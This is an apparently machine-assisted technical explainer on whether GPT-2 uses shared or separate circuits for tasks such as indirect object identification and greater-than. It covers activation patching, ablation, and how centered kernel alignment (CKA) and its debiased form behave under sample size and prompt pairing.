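# Reading layer-by-layer similarity in GPT-2: do two tasks share a mechanism or use separate circuits?

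## GPT-2, its tasks, and what it means to share a mechanism

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It is tiny by present standards, which is much of its appeal to researchers who study the insides of neural networks, because they can switch off its parts one at a time and see what stops working. Among other things, they want to know whether the model uses the same internal mechanism for two different tasks or a separate one for each.

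A quick way to start on that question is to compare the model's internal activations on the two tasks, one layer at a time, using a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when examples with similar activations in one set also have similar activations in the other. Plotting it from the first layer to the last gives a similarity curve, and researchers sometimes treat the curve's shape as evidence about mechanism. Whether that is justified depends on how GPT-2 works and on which of at least three possible meanings "the same machinery" has.

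### The model

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, described four sizes of the model. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer holds 12 attention heads and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is an ordinary small neural network), so the model has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. These are its components. The next size up, GPT-2 medium, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, and some studies use it because GPT-2 small cannot do their task. (Parameter counts differ by source. Radford and colleagues give 117 million and 345 million. Hugging Face, a site that distributes the weights, lists 124 million for the small model, and Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium* page lists 355 million. The models are the same.)

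The components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. The name and the picture come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each position in the text, the stream starts as the token's embedding (the vector that the model has learned for that token) plus a vector for the position. Write $x_\ell$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,h}$ for the output of head $h$, and $m_\ell$ for the output of the MLP block. Leaving out a normalization step before each read, the layer computes

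$$x'_\ell = x_\ell + \sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\ell,h}(x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x'_\ell + m_\ell(x'_\ell).$$

Heads and MLP blocks "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a learned matrix, and "write" to it by adding a vector. The heads in a layer work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight, or attention, to give each token so far. It then takes a weighted mix of the stream at those tokens, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. An MLP block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

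Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a component can use what any earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. So the activations entering layer 9 still contain much of what the earlier layers wrote, whether or not layer 9 or any later layer uses it. A CKA score on the whole residual stream is computed from all of it.

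### Three tasks

GPT-2 small cannot do much, which limits the choice of test cases. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-2 small's results on 46 tasks. The model scored 0.77 on language tasks, not far from the 0.83 average of six large instruction-tuned models, but well below the chance level of 0.25 on general reasoning. The standard tasks for circuit research are therefore simple completions with easily checked answers.

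In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ring to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two logits. This gap, the logit difference, is the usual yardstick for the task. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of only about 80%, presumably because it scores the model's top choice among all tokens and not a contest between two names.)

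The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. Hanna and colleagues scored the model by the total probability it assigns to valid endings minus the total for invalid ones. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%. In outline, a few attention heads in the middle layers bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks of the last four layers raise the probability of later years.

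Colored Objects is a small reading-comprehension task. After one worked example, the prompt lists three objects, such as a green cup, a red book and a black pen, and ends with a question about the color of the cup. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) adapted it from an existing benchmark in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They chose it because it has no obvious linguistic overlap with IOI but might need a similar process, since in both tasks the model has to pick one of several candidates from the text and copy it. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the task. GPT-2 medium was right only 49.6% of the time, though it always named one of the three listed colors.

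IOI and greater-than are still in use. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) applies both tasks to GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of it. It also uses CKA on the residual stream, but to compare two models on the same text rather than two tasks inside one model.

### Circuits, patching and ablation

A circuit is a set of components and connections that causally accounts for a model's behavior on a task. To show that a head has a causal role, a researcher has to change its output and see whether the answer changes, because the output can correlate with the right answer without affecting the model's answer.

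Activation patching is one way to do that. Take two prompts that differ in one word:

- Prompt A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Prompt B: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The researcher runs the model on A and stores every activation, then runs it on B. On a third run, again on B, the researcher replaces the output of one head with its stored value from A and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. If the model's output shifts toward "Mary", that head carries information that helps decide between the names. If the model's output doesn't change, the head probably doesn't carry that information.

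The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Suppose A is the prompt of interest and B is its corrupted version. The swap above puts A's activation into a run on B, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). The reverse, noising, puts B's activation into a run on A, which tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one is sufficient, but neither is necessary.

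Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures what the model loses. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's average value as if it were a constant. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice. "Ablation" usually suggests deleting a signal, while "patching" means replacing it with another value, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one type of ablation.

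With a refinement of patching that follows the effect along particular connections, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. In outline it has three steps:

1. Detect the repeated name. At the second "John", a group of heads attends back to the first "John" or to the token just after it, and writes a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. Inhibit attention to it. At the end of the sentence, four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John".
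3. Copy the other name. Heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed, most of their attention lands on "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything except these heads and the MLP blocks, 87% of the full model's logit difference remained. The account is incomplete, since a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. It is still one of the most detailed explanations of a behavior in GPT-2, and a natural reference point for asking what another task shares with it.

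### Three things that "shared" can mean

Saying that two tasks share a mechanism could mean that the model encodes the same information for both, uses the same components, or follows the same algorithm. These often occur together, but in some cases in GPT-2 only one or two of them hold.

Two tasks show feature reuse when they draw on the same encoded information, whatever they then do with it. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts like "1732 is smaller than 17", which the greater-than circuit could have solved. Instead, the model always repeated the two digits it had just seen (here, 32), using an entirely different set of heads and MLP blocks. Yet the same year token enters the residual stream with the same embedding in both tasks, and Hanna and colleagues found that these embeddings already place the years roughly in order. The tasks therefore share an encoded feature but use different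 components and procedures (one repeats the number, the other favors larger numbers).

Two tasks can use the same component for different jobs. Induction heads continue repeated patterns: if "A B" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "A" again, they raise the probability of "B". Two of the heads in the IOI circuit do this on repeated sequences of random tokens. In IOI, though, they pass on a pointer to the first "John", which the inhibiting heads then use, and the task doesn't require copying the token that followed it. The two jobs still overlap, because in both the heads begin by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) make a similar distinction in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. They set aside components that a model uses for unrelated things because it has far more tasks than neurons, and look for components that two tasks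 share because both need the same function.

Finally, two circuits can share an algorithm and nothing else. Merullo and colleagues found the IOI procedure again in GPT-2 medium, with minor differences. GPT-2 medium is a separate network with its own heads and a residual stream of a different width, so it shares no components or directions with GPT-2 small. Something similar happens within GPT-2 small itself. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all its name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally play little part took over the copying. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only how common the tokens in a copying task were. The circuits they found in the Pythia models differed in structure but carried out the same computation.

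In the strict sense, two tasks share a mechanism when the same components do the same job, in the same causal order, for both. Feature reuse alone falls well short of this. At the other extreme, two tasks use separate circuits when the components that causally drive one do not drive the other. This seems to be the case in GPT-2 for IOI and sequence completion. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes each task's circuit as useless for the other task.

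The meaning of two tasks is a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. For a prompt like "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small should favor earlier years. Hanna and colleagues found that it favors later ones, because the prompt activates the circuit that handles greater-than. The two tasks share a mechanism even though their correct answers are opposite. The prompt "1732 is smaller than 17" has much the same correct answers as greater-than but doesn't use that circuit.

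### Why the answer matters, and the three readings

Finding a circuit takes a lot of work, which would hardly be worthwhile if each circuit explained only one task. Merullo and colleagues argue that with a separate circuit for every task, researchers would be no better off than with the whole model. But if tasks share mechanisms, an explanation of IOI also applies, at least in part, to tasks nobody has analyzed yet.

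Sharing can also cause problems when developers edit a model's internals to correct a particular fault. Lan and colleagues note that editing one circuit may affect another that shares parts with it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks in five newer models and found that ablating one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as ablating those tasks' own circuits did. Anyone planning an edit would like to know beforehand which other tasks are at risk, but running interventions on every pair of tasks is slow. A layer-by-layer similarity curve is attractive because it takes a few minutes to compute.

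There are three common readings of it:

- If similarity is high in the early layers and low in the late ones, the two tasks reuse the same low-level features and then process them differently.
- If similarity is high throughout, the tasks share a mechanism.
- If similarity is low throughout, they run on separate circuits.

The first reading has some indirect support. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M using gradients instead of CKA, and found that early attention heads are used broadly across tasks while late layers serve narrower groups of them. But each reading infers a claim about features, components or algorithms from a score about which examples are alike. No controlled study appears to have tested that inference in GPT-2, so the readings are best treated as hypotheses.

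## Computing CKA and correcting its sample-size bias

Each point on a similarity curve comes from running GPT-2 on $n$ prompts from each task and storing the activations at one layer. This gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, each with one row per prompt and one column per activation dimension (768 for the residual stream of GPT-2 small). CKA compares the relationships among the rows of $X$ with those among the rows of $Y$, so there must be a reason to pair prompt $i$ of one task with prompt $i$ of the other, and we assume for now that there is.

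### The score, step by step

The usual definition of CKA comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They wanted to compare separate networks that process the same examples, but the arithmetic is the same for comparing two tasks.

1. Center the columns. Subtract from each column its average over the prompts, separately for $X$ and $Y$. Each row now describes how a prompt differs from the average prompt of its own task.
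2. Form the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $X$. It is large and positive when those two prompts differ from the average in the same direction.
3. Take the inner product of the two Gram matrices: multiply matching entries and add them all up. The sum is large when pairs of prompts that are alike in $X$ are also alike in $Y$. (Divided by $(n-1)^2$, it is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent.)
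4. Normalize. Divide by the Frobenius norm of each Gram matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The result is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The first form is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. The second form gives the same value but uses inner products between columns instead of rows. Its matrices are 768 by 768 however many prompts there are, which saves memory when $n$ is large. Its numerator is a sum of squares, so the score can't be negative.

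Four prompts are enough to see how this behaves. Let $x = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ record some yes-or-no property of the prompts, and let $z = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ record another. Both columns already average to zero. The Gram matrix of $x$ alone, and that of the two-column matrix $(x, z)$, are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&1&1\\ -1&-1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&-2\\ 0&2&-2&0\\ 0&-2&2&0\\ -2&0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

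- Between $x$ and $3x$, CKA is 1. Tripling the column multiplies every entry of the Gram matrix by 9, and the normalization divides that out again.
- Between $x$ and $z$, CKA is 0. The numerator is $(x \cdot z)^2$, and $x \cdot z = 1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$.
- Between $x$ and $(x, z)$, CKA is 0.71. The inner product of $K$ and $L$ is 16, and their norms are 4 and $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$.

In the last case, the second matrix contains an unaltered copy of the first, but the score is well below 1. CKA goes down when one task's activations contain all the information in the other's plus some of their own.

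### What leaves the score unchanged

Uniform scaling doesn't change CKA, as the first comparison shows. Adding a constant vector to every row doesn't change it either, because centering removes the vector. So two tasks can have very different average activations and still score 1.

Rotations and reflections of the activation space have no effect either. Rotate $(x, z)$ by 45 degrees, and its columns become $(1.41, 0, 0, -1.41)$ and $(0, 1.41, -1.41, 0)$, up to sign. They look nothing like the old ones, but the inner products between rows are the same, and CKA uses only those. For two separately trained networks this is what one wants, since neuron 12 of one has no particular relation to neuron 12 of the other. (Inside one model the axes are the same for both tasks, so here the score discards information that a researcher does have.)

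A linear map that stretches some directions more than others does change the score. Multiplying only the second column of $(x, z)$ by 10 lowers its score against $x$ from 0.71 to 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, although a network's next layer could undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights. Their main reason is a theorem that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank activation matrix with at least as many columns as rows. This holds because some invertible linear map turns any one of these matrices into any other. Such a score would be useless for GPT-2 small with a few hundred prompts.

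They also argue that how much activations vary along a direction is informative. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and a score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps can't distinguish a match in these components from a match in tiny ones. CKA weights each direction by its variance, though this means a few dominant directions can determine the score.

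To test the choice, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different starting points and used each score to match every layer of one copy to the corresponding layer of another. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that, unlike CKA, ignores invertible linear maps, was right at most 10.6% of the time. The order reversed on Transformers, which include GPT-2. On translation models, with activations read from the residual stream, the better version of CCA was right 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. That test used 75,804 tokens, so the activation matrices had far more rows than columns and the theorem's problem didn't arise.

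### Why unrelated activations can score 0.88

With few prompts, CKA can be high even between unrelated activations. This happens because the diagonal entries of both Gram matrices, which measure each prompt's similarity to itself, are always positive.

The size of the effect depends on how many directions the activations really use. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of $X$, which are the variances along its principal directions. Write $T = \sum_k \lambda_k$ for the total variance. The effective dimension is the participation ratio

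$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

It equals 768 if all 768 directions have the same variance, and it is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

Now let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be independent random draws, with no relation between the two matrices.

- A diagonal entry of $K$ is the squared length of a row, which is about $T_X$.
- An off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent rows. It averages zero, and its average square is $\sum_k \lambda_k^2 = T_X^2/D_X$.
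- In the numerator of CKA, the $n$ diagonal products contribute about $n\,T_X T_Y$. The off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive, so on average they cancel.
- In the denominator nothing cancels, because the norm squares every entry: $\|K\|_F^2 \approx nT_X^2 + n^2\,T_X^2/D_X = nT_X^2\,(1 + n/D_X)$, and likewise for $L$.

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/D_X)(1+n/D_Y)}} = \frac{D}{n+D} \quad \text{if } D_X = D_Y = D.$$

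Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the same formula for matrices of independent random numbers, where $D$ is simply the number of columns. An older approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* differs only by an extra 1 in the denominator. For unrelated activations, then, one should expect scores like these:

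| Effective dimension | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The dependence on $D$ is at least as troublesome for similarity curves as the dependence on $n$, because the number of prompts is normally the same at every layer but the effective dimension can vary. Suppose that two unrelated sets of 100 activations have an effective dimension of 100 in the early layers and 10 in the late ones. Their CKA would fall from about 0.50 to 0.09 only because $D$ changed, but a researcher might read the curve as early feature reuse followed by separate processing.

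Murphy and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks when they compared the layers of two image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity for the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, and it rose in much the same way after they shuffled the brain data so that no recording matched its picture. For magnetoencephalography, one of the two types of recording, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal, so all of the apparent similarity came from the shapes of the data.

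Murphy and colleagues recommend shuffled and random controls for this reason. Shuffling is also a better guide to the baseline than plugging an estimated $D$ into the formula, because an estimate from few prompts is too low (with 100 prompts it can't exceed 99). For ordinary CKA one doesn't even need to run the shuffles, since their average has an exact form:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat D_X\,\hat D_Y}}{n-1},$$

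where $\hat D_X$ and $\hat D_Y$ are the participation ratios in the sample itself. In the four-prompt example both are 1, so the average should be 1/3. And it is: the entries of $z$ have six possible arrangements, of which two equal $x$ or $-x$ and score 1, while the other four score 0.

### The debiased estimator

Since the diagonal causes the problem, the remedy is to leave it out. Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC in 2007 that does so, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $n$ ones. Then

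$$h(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right],$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{h(K,L)}{\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the old inner product without the diagonal. The other two redo the centering in a way that doesn't bring the diagonal back in. The formula looks expensive but isn't. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}$ is the inner product of the two matrices' column sums. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) describe the whole procedure for the residual streams of the Pythia language models, in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. (Anyone copying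 it should note that the printed formula lacks the square root in the denominator.)

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about zero for unrelated activations, so it must often be negative. In the four-prompt example, $x$ and $z$ now score −0.5 instead of 0. Of the six possible arrangements, two score 1 and four score −0.5, so the average is exactly 0. The scatter shrinks quickly with more prompts. For unrelated data in which no handful of prompts dominates, the standard deviation of the score is roughly $\sqrt{2}/n$, or 0.014 with 100 prompts. A small negative score therefore means that the researcher has found no similarity, not that the two tasks are opposed. Replacing negative scores with zero before averaging would bring back some of the upward bias.

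Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both versions of CKA in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, a study of how to tell whether one language model derives from another. They generated two unrelated sets of $n = 200$ Gaussian random vectors with $D = 8{,}192$ dimensions. Ordinary CKA was 0.976, as $D/(n+D)$ predicts, and debiased CKA was 0.001.

With real activations the correction was much smaller. Tang and colleagues also fed 200 prompts to 14 language models and compared the activations at layer 18. For pairs from different model families, the correction lowered the average score only from 0.718 to 0.646, presumably because the effective dimension of real activations is far below their width, which leaves less bias to remove. Some of the remaining similarity doesn't depend on training. In another test, on seven unrelated models, debiased CKA averaged 0.69. With all the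 weights replaced by random ones, it averaged 0.46. The models in each pair had processed the same text. So although zero is the right baseline for random numbers, two sets of network activations can score well above zero without any interesting relation between them.

Debiasing also helps when the activations are noisy. Random noise raises their effective dimension, so it should increase ordinary CKA, whereas a good similarity measure would decrease. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA between language-model activations increased when the researchers added noise or scrambled the correspondence between examples, but debiased CKA didn't.

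The correction accounts for the limited number of prompts, but not for recording only some of the neurons. Chun and colleagues make this distinction in disagreeing with Murphy and colleagues' reading of the correction. Suppose two brains represent pictures identically with an effective dimension of 100, and a researcher records 100 neurons from each. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, the debiased score would be about 0.5 instead of 1. This matters mostly in neuroscience, since a researcher can record all 768 dimensions in GPT-2.

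Debiased CKA is generally still biased. Each $h$ is an unbiased estimate when the neurons are fixed, but a ratio of unbiased estimates generally isn't. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists when the neurons are also a random sample. They construct a family of cases, indexed by a probability $p$, in which the true CKA is $p/\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}$. The expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in $p$, and this expression isn't, so the two can't be equal over any range of $p$. In practice the remaining bias is usually small. Researchers who process prompts in batches can reduce it further by averaging each of the three $h$ terms over batches and dividing once at the end. Brown and colleagues instead computed CKA for each of 1,000 batches and averaged the scores.

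### Linear or RBF kernel, and how many prompts

So far the similarity of two prompts has been an inner product, which makes this linear CKA. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The bandwidth $\sigma$, which researchers usually set to a fraction of the median distance between examples, controls how far apart two prompts can be and still count as similar. With a small $\sigma$ only close neighbors matter, while linear CKA mostly reflects the overall layout.

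Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and linear CKA has become the default. Their results give some reason to doubt that choice for GPT-2. In the layer-matching test on translation Transformers, linear CKA got 73.6% from the residual stream, while an RBF kernel with $\sigma$ at 0.4 of the median distance got 98.1%. But the RBF result depends on the bandwidth. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 of the median distance, it dropped to 76.2%, and on the image classifiers that setting did clearly worse than linear CKA (80.6% against 99.3%). It seems sensible to compute a similarity curve with both kernels and to be suspicious of any feature that appears in only one.

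Narrow kernels also need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on growing subsets of a large image collection. Scores from linear CKA and most RBF kernels stabilized at about 10,000 images. The RBF kernel with $\sigma$ at 0.2 of the median distance needed 30,000, and even then its scores varied slightly more between subsets. These numbers probably don't transfer to GPT-2, since sentences from 15 templates are far less varied than photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

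There doesn't seem to be a general rule for how many prompts are enough. Xiong and colleagues found that the way CKA's variance depended on the numbers of inputs and neurons differed greatly across settings. The simplest check is to recompute the curve on several random subsets of the prompts and see how much it changes. No subset should contain the same prompt twice, because the debiased formula doesn't remove the match between a prompt and its copy, which lies off the diagonal.

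## Pairing the prompts of two tasks and choosing which activations to compare

If you split 200 IOI prompts at random into two sets of 100 and run both through GPT-2, the expected debiased CKA between their activations is zero at any layer where it is defined, even though the model, task and circuit are the same. CKA is high when prompts 1 and 2 of one set are related to each other in the same way as prompts 1 and 2 of the other, and so on for every pair of rows. After a random split, prompt 1 of one set has no particular connection to prompt 1 of the other.

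Two different tasks normally have no natural pairing between their prompts. IOI prompts, for example, are about people and gifts, while greater-than prompts are about wars and years. A researcher who stacks the two sets in an arbitrary order will probably get a similarity curve near zero at every layer, and might take it as evidence of separate circuits.

### Row order can lower the score or raise it

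In the four-prompt example, swapping the second and third rows of $x = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ gives $z = (1, -1, 1, -1)$. The score against $x$ falls from 1 to 0, even though only the order of the activations has changed.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, measured the same effect on real activations. They took small language models that had each learned a single language, gave two models translations of the same sentences, and compared the activations with linear CKA. Then they shuffled the sentences on one side and compared again. These are their last-layer averages over 36 language pairs and four collections of sentences:

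| What each row contains | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the sentence's tokens | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Average weighted toward later tokens | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| A single word, matched to its translation | 0.36 | 0.03 |

(The shuffled scores are above zero presumably because this was ordinary CKA, with its sample-size bias.)

Row order can also produce a high score between unrelated tasks. Suppose each task's prompts fall into two equal groups, and the difference between the groups accounts for a fraction $f$ of the variance in the activations. The rest of the variance is spread evenly over $D$ directions and has no relation to the other task. If both sets list one group first and then the other, then with many prompts

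$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{f^2}{f^2 + (1-f)^2/D}.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $D = 50$, this is 0.76. The groups in the two tasks can be unrelated. For example, they could be two sentence templates for IOI and the nouns "war" and "voyage" for greater-than. A script that loops over templates and nouns would sort the prompts this way even if nobody intended it. Debiasing doesn't help because the matching entries are off the diagonal.

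Shuffling all the rows doesn't expose the problem either, because the score drops to about zero, which makes 0.76 look like strong evidence of a relation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that grouped or clustered samples need shuffles that preserve the grouping. Here, shuffling only within each group would leave the score near 0.76, showing that the individual pairs contribute nothing to it.

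### Designs that give each row a partner

One solution is to write paired prompts that share a name or a number. For example, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and "1732 is smaller than 17" could both be row $i$ of their sets, since they contain the same year. For IOI, *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) filled twelve templates with names from a list of 149, plus a place and an object from lists of 16. A second task could use the same two names in the same row. A score above the shuffled baseline then means the activations vary with the shared name or year in a similar way on both tasks. This is evidence of feature reuse at most, and part of the score may come from the shared words alone. It isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, because the model could encode the year the same way for both tasks and then process it with different components.

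The closest precedent is research on multilingual models, in which translations serve as paired prompts; an early example is *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019). *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (Del and Fishel, 2022) tested whether CKA in this design matched what the models could do. Del and Fishel trained three versions of a multilingual model that differed only in how they normalized activations, and fine-tuned each on English examples of a sentence-classification task. All three did about equally well in French (0.72 accuracy) and Bulgarian (0.70 to 0.72), so what they had learned in English carried over. But in one version, CKA between English sentences and their translations dropped to about zero from the middle layer on. In those layers, the French sentence nearest to an English one, out of 10,000, was still the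 correct translation more than half the time. So even with well-chosen pairs, a CKA near zero doesn't establish that the model treats the two inputs differently.

Del and Fishel argue that CKA suits comparisons between models better than comparisons within one model, where the neurons already correspond. Their alternative correlates each neuron's values on one set of prompts with the same neuron's values on the other, then averages the absolute correlations over all neurons. This method found the similarity that CKA missed. It still needs paired rows, and taking absolute values raises its baseline above zero, to about 0.08 for unrelated activations with 100 prompts.

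Another design gives both tasks the same text and appends a different question for each. For example, a list of colored objects could end with a question about the color of the cup or about the number of objects. This matches the content of the prompts very closely. But each token in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at every token before the question are identical for both tasks, at every layer. CKA there is 1, and an average over all tokens will be close to 1 if the shared text is long. Only the tokens from the question onward are informative. Putting the question first avoids identical activations on the shared text, since the question can then affect how the model processes it. The design also requires a model that can answer both questions, which rules out many tasks for GPT-2 small.

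Fine-tuning two copies of GPT-2, each on one of the tasks, lets a researcher run the same texts through both instead of using different prompts. Kornblith and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers. Networks trained on two different collections of photographs had similar early layers, and were much less similar to untrained networks. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023) compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned copies, using averaged token activations from 100 sentences at the embedding and each of the 12 layers.

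Comparing fine-tuned copies measures what fine-tuning changed, which may have little to do with how the original GPT-2 performs the tasks. The copies begin as identical networks, so their similarity is 1 at every layer until training lowers it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models with their fine-tuned versions and found the largest changes in the later layers on every task. Copies fine-tuned on almost any two tasks will therefore probably have high similarity in the early layers and lower similarity in the later ones, whether or not the original model reuses low-level features for both tasks.

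### When the prompts have no natural pairs

Vance and Flynn (2024), in *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, tried the unpaired comparison. Their models estimate a person's heart rate from video of the face, and often do badly on videos unlike the ones they trained on. Vance and Flynn ran a single model on two sets of videos, computed CKA between the sets' activations at each layer, and averaged over the layers. They used this average, which they called DS-sim, as one measure of how much the sets differ. If the inputs were prompts instead of videos, DS-sim would be the average height of the layer-by-layer similarity curve.

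Vance and Flynn doubted DS-sim from the start, because the score might reflect incidental features "resulting simply from a mismatch of data". They trained models on each of 21 sets of videos and correlated DS-sim with the models' errors on the other sets. A good measure would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation for DS-sim averaged −0.125, ranged from −0.51 to 0.29 depending on the training set, and was never significant. Vance and Flynn attribute this to irrelevant differences between unmatched videos, such as where in the heartbeat each one starts. DS-sim still picked out an extreme case, in which someone had projected pulsating light onto people's faces.

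Two other scores in the same study did much better, and both compare activations on the same inputs. Model-sim runs two models, one trained on each set, on the same videos (correlation −0.896). DS-diff uses only one model, computes CKA between every two layers on the old videos and again on the new videos, and averages the absolute differences between the two tables (correlation 0.781, with a positive sign expected). One could compute DS-diff on IOI and greater-than prompts without pairing them. It would measure whether the geometry changes from layer to layer in the same way on both tasks, though two tasks could match on this measure while using unrelated features.

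Inside one model there is a more direct method, which is to compare directions instead of prompts. Both tasks use the same coordinates, so their covariance matrices are directly comparable. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{\|XY^\top\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

This is the formula for CKA with $XY^\top$ in place of $Y^\top X$. The numerator sums the squared inner products between every prompt of one task and every prompt of the other, so the order of the rows doesn't matter and the sets can have different sizes. With few prompts this score is too low, whereas ordinary CKA is too high. For two sets of $n$ prompts from the same task, this score is about $n/(n+D)$, where $D$ is the effective dimension. With $n = 100$ and $D = 25$, that is 0.8.

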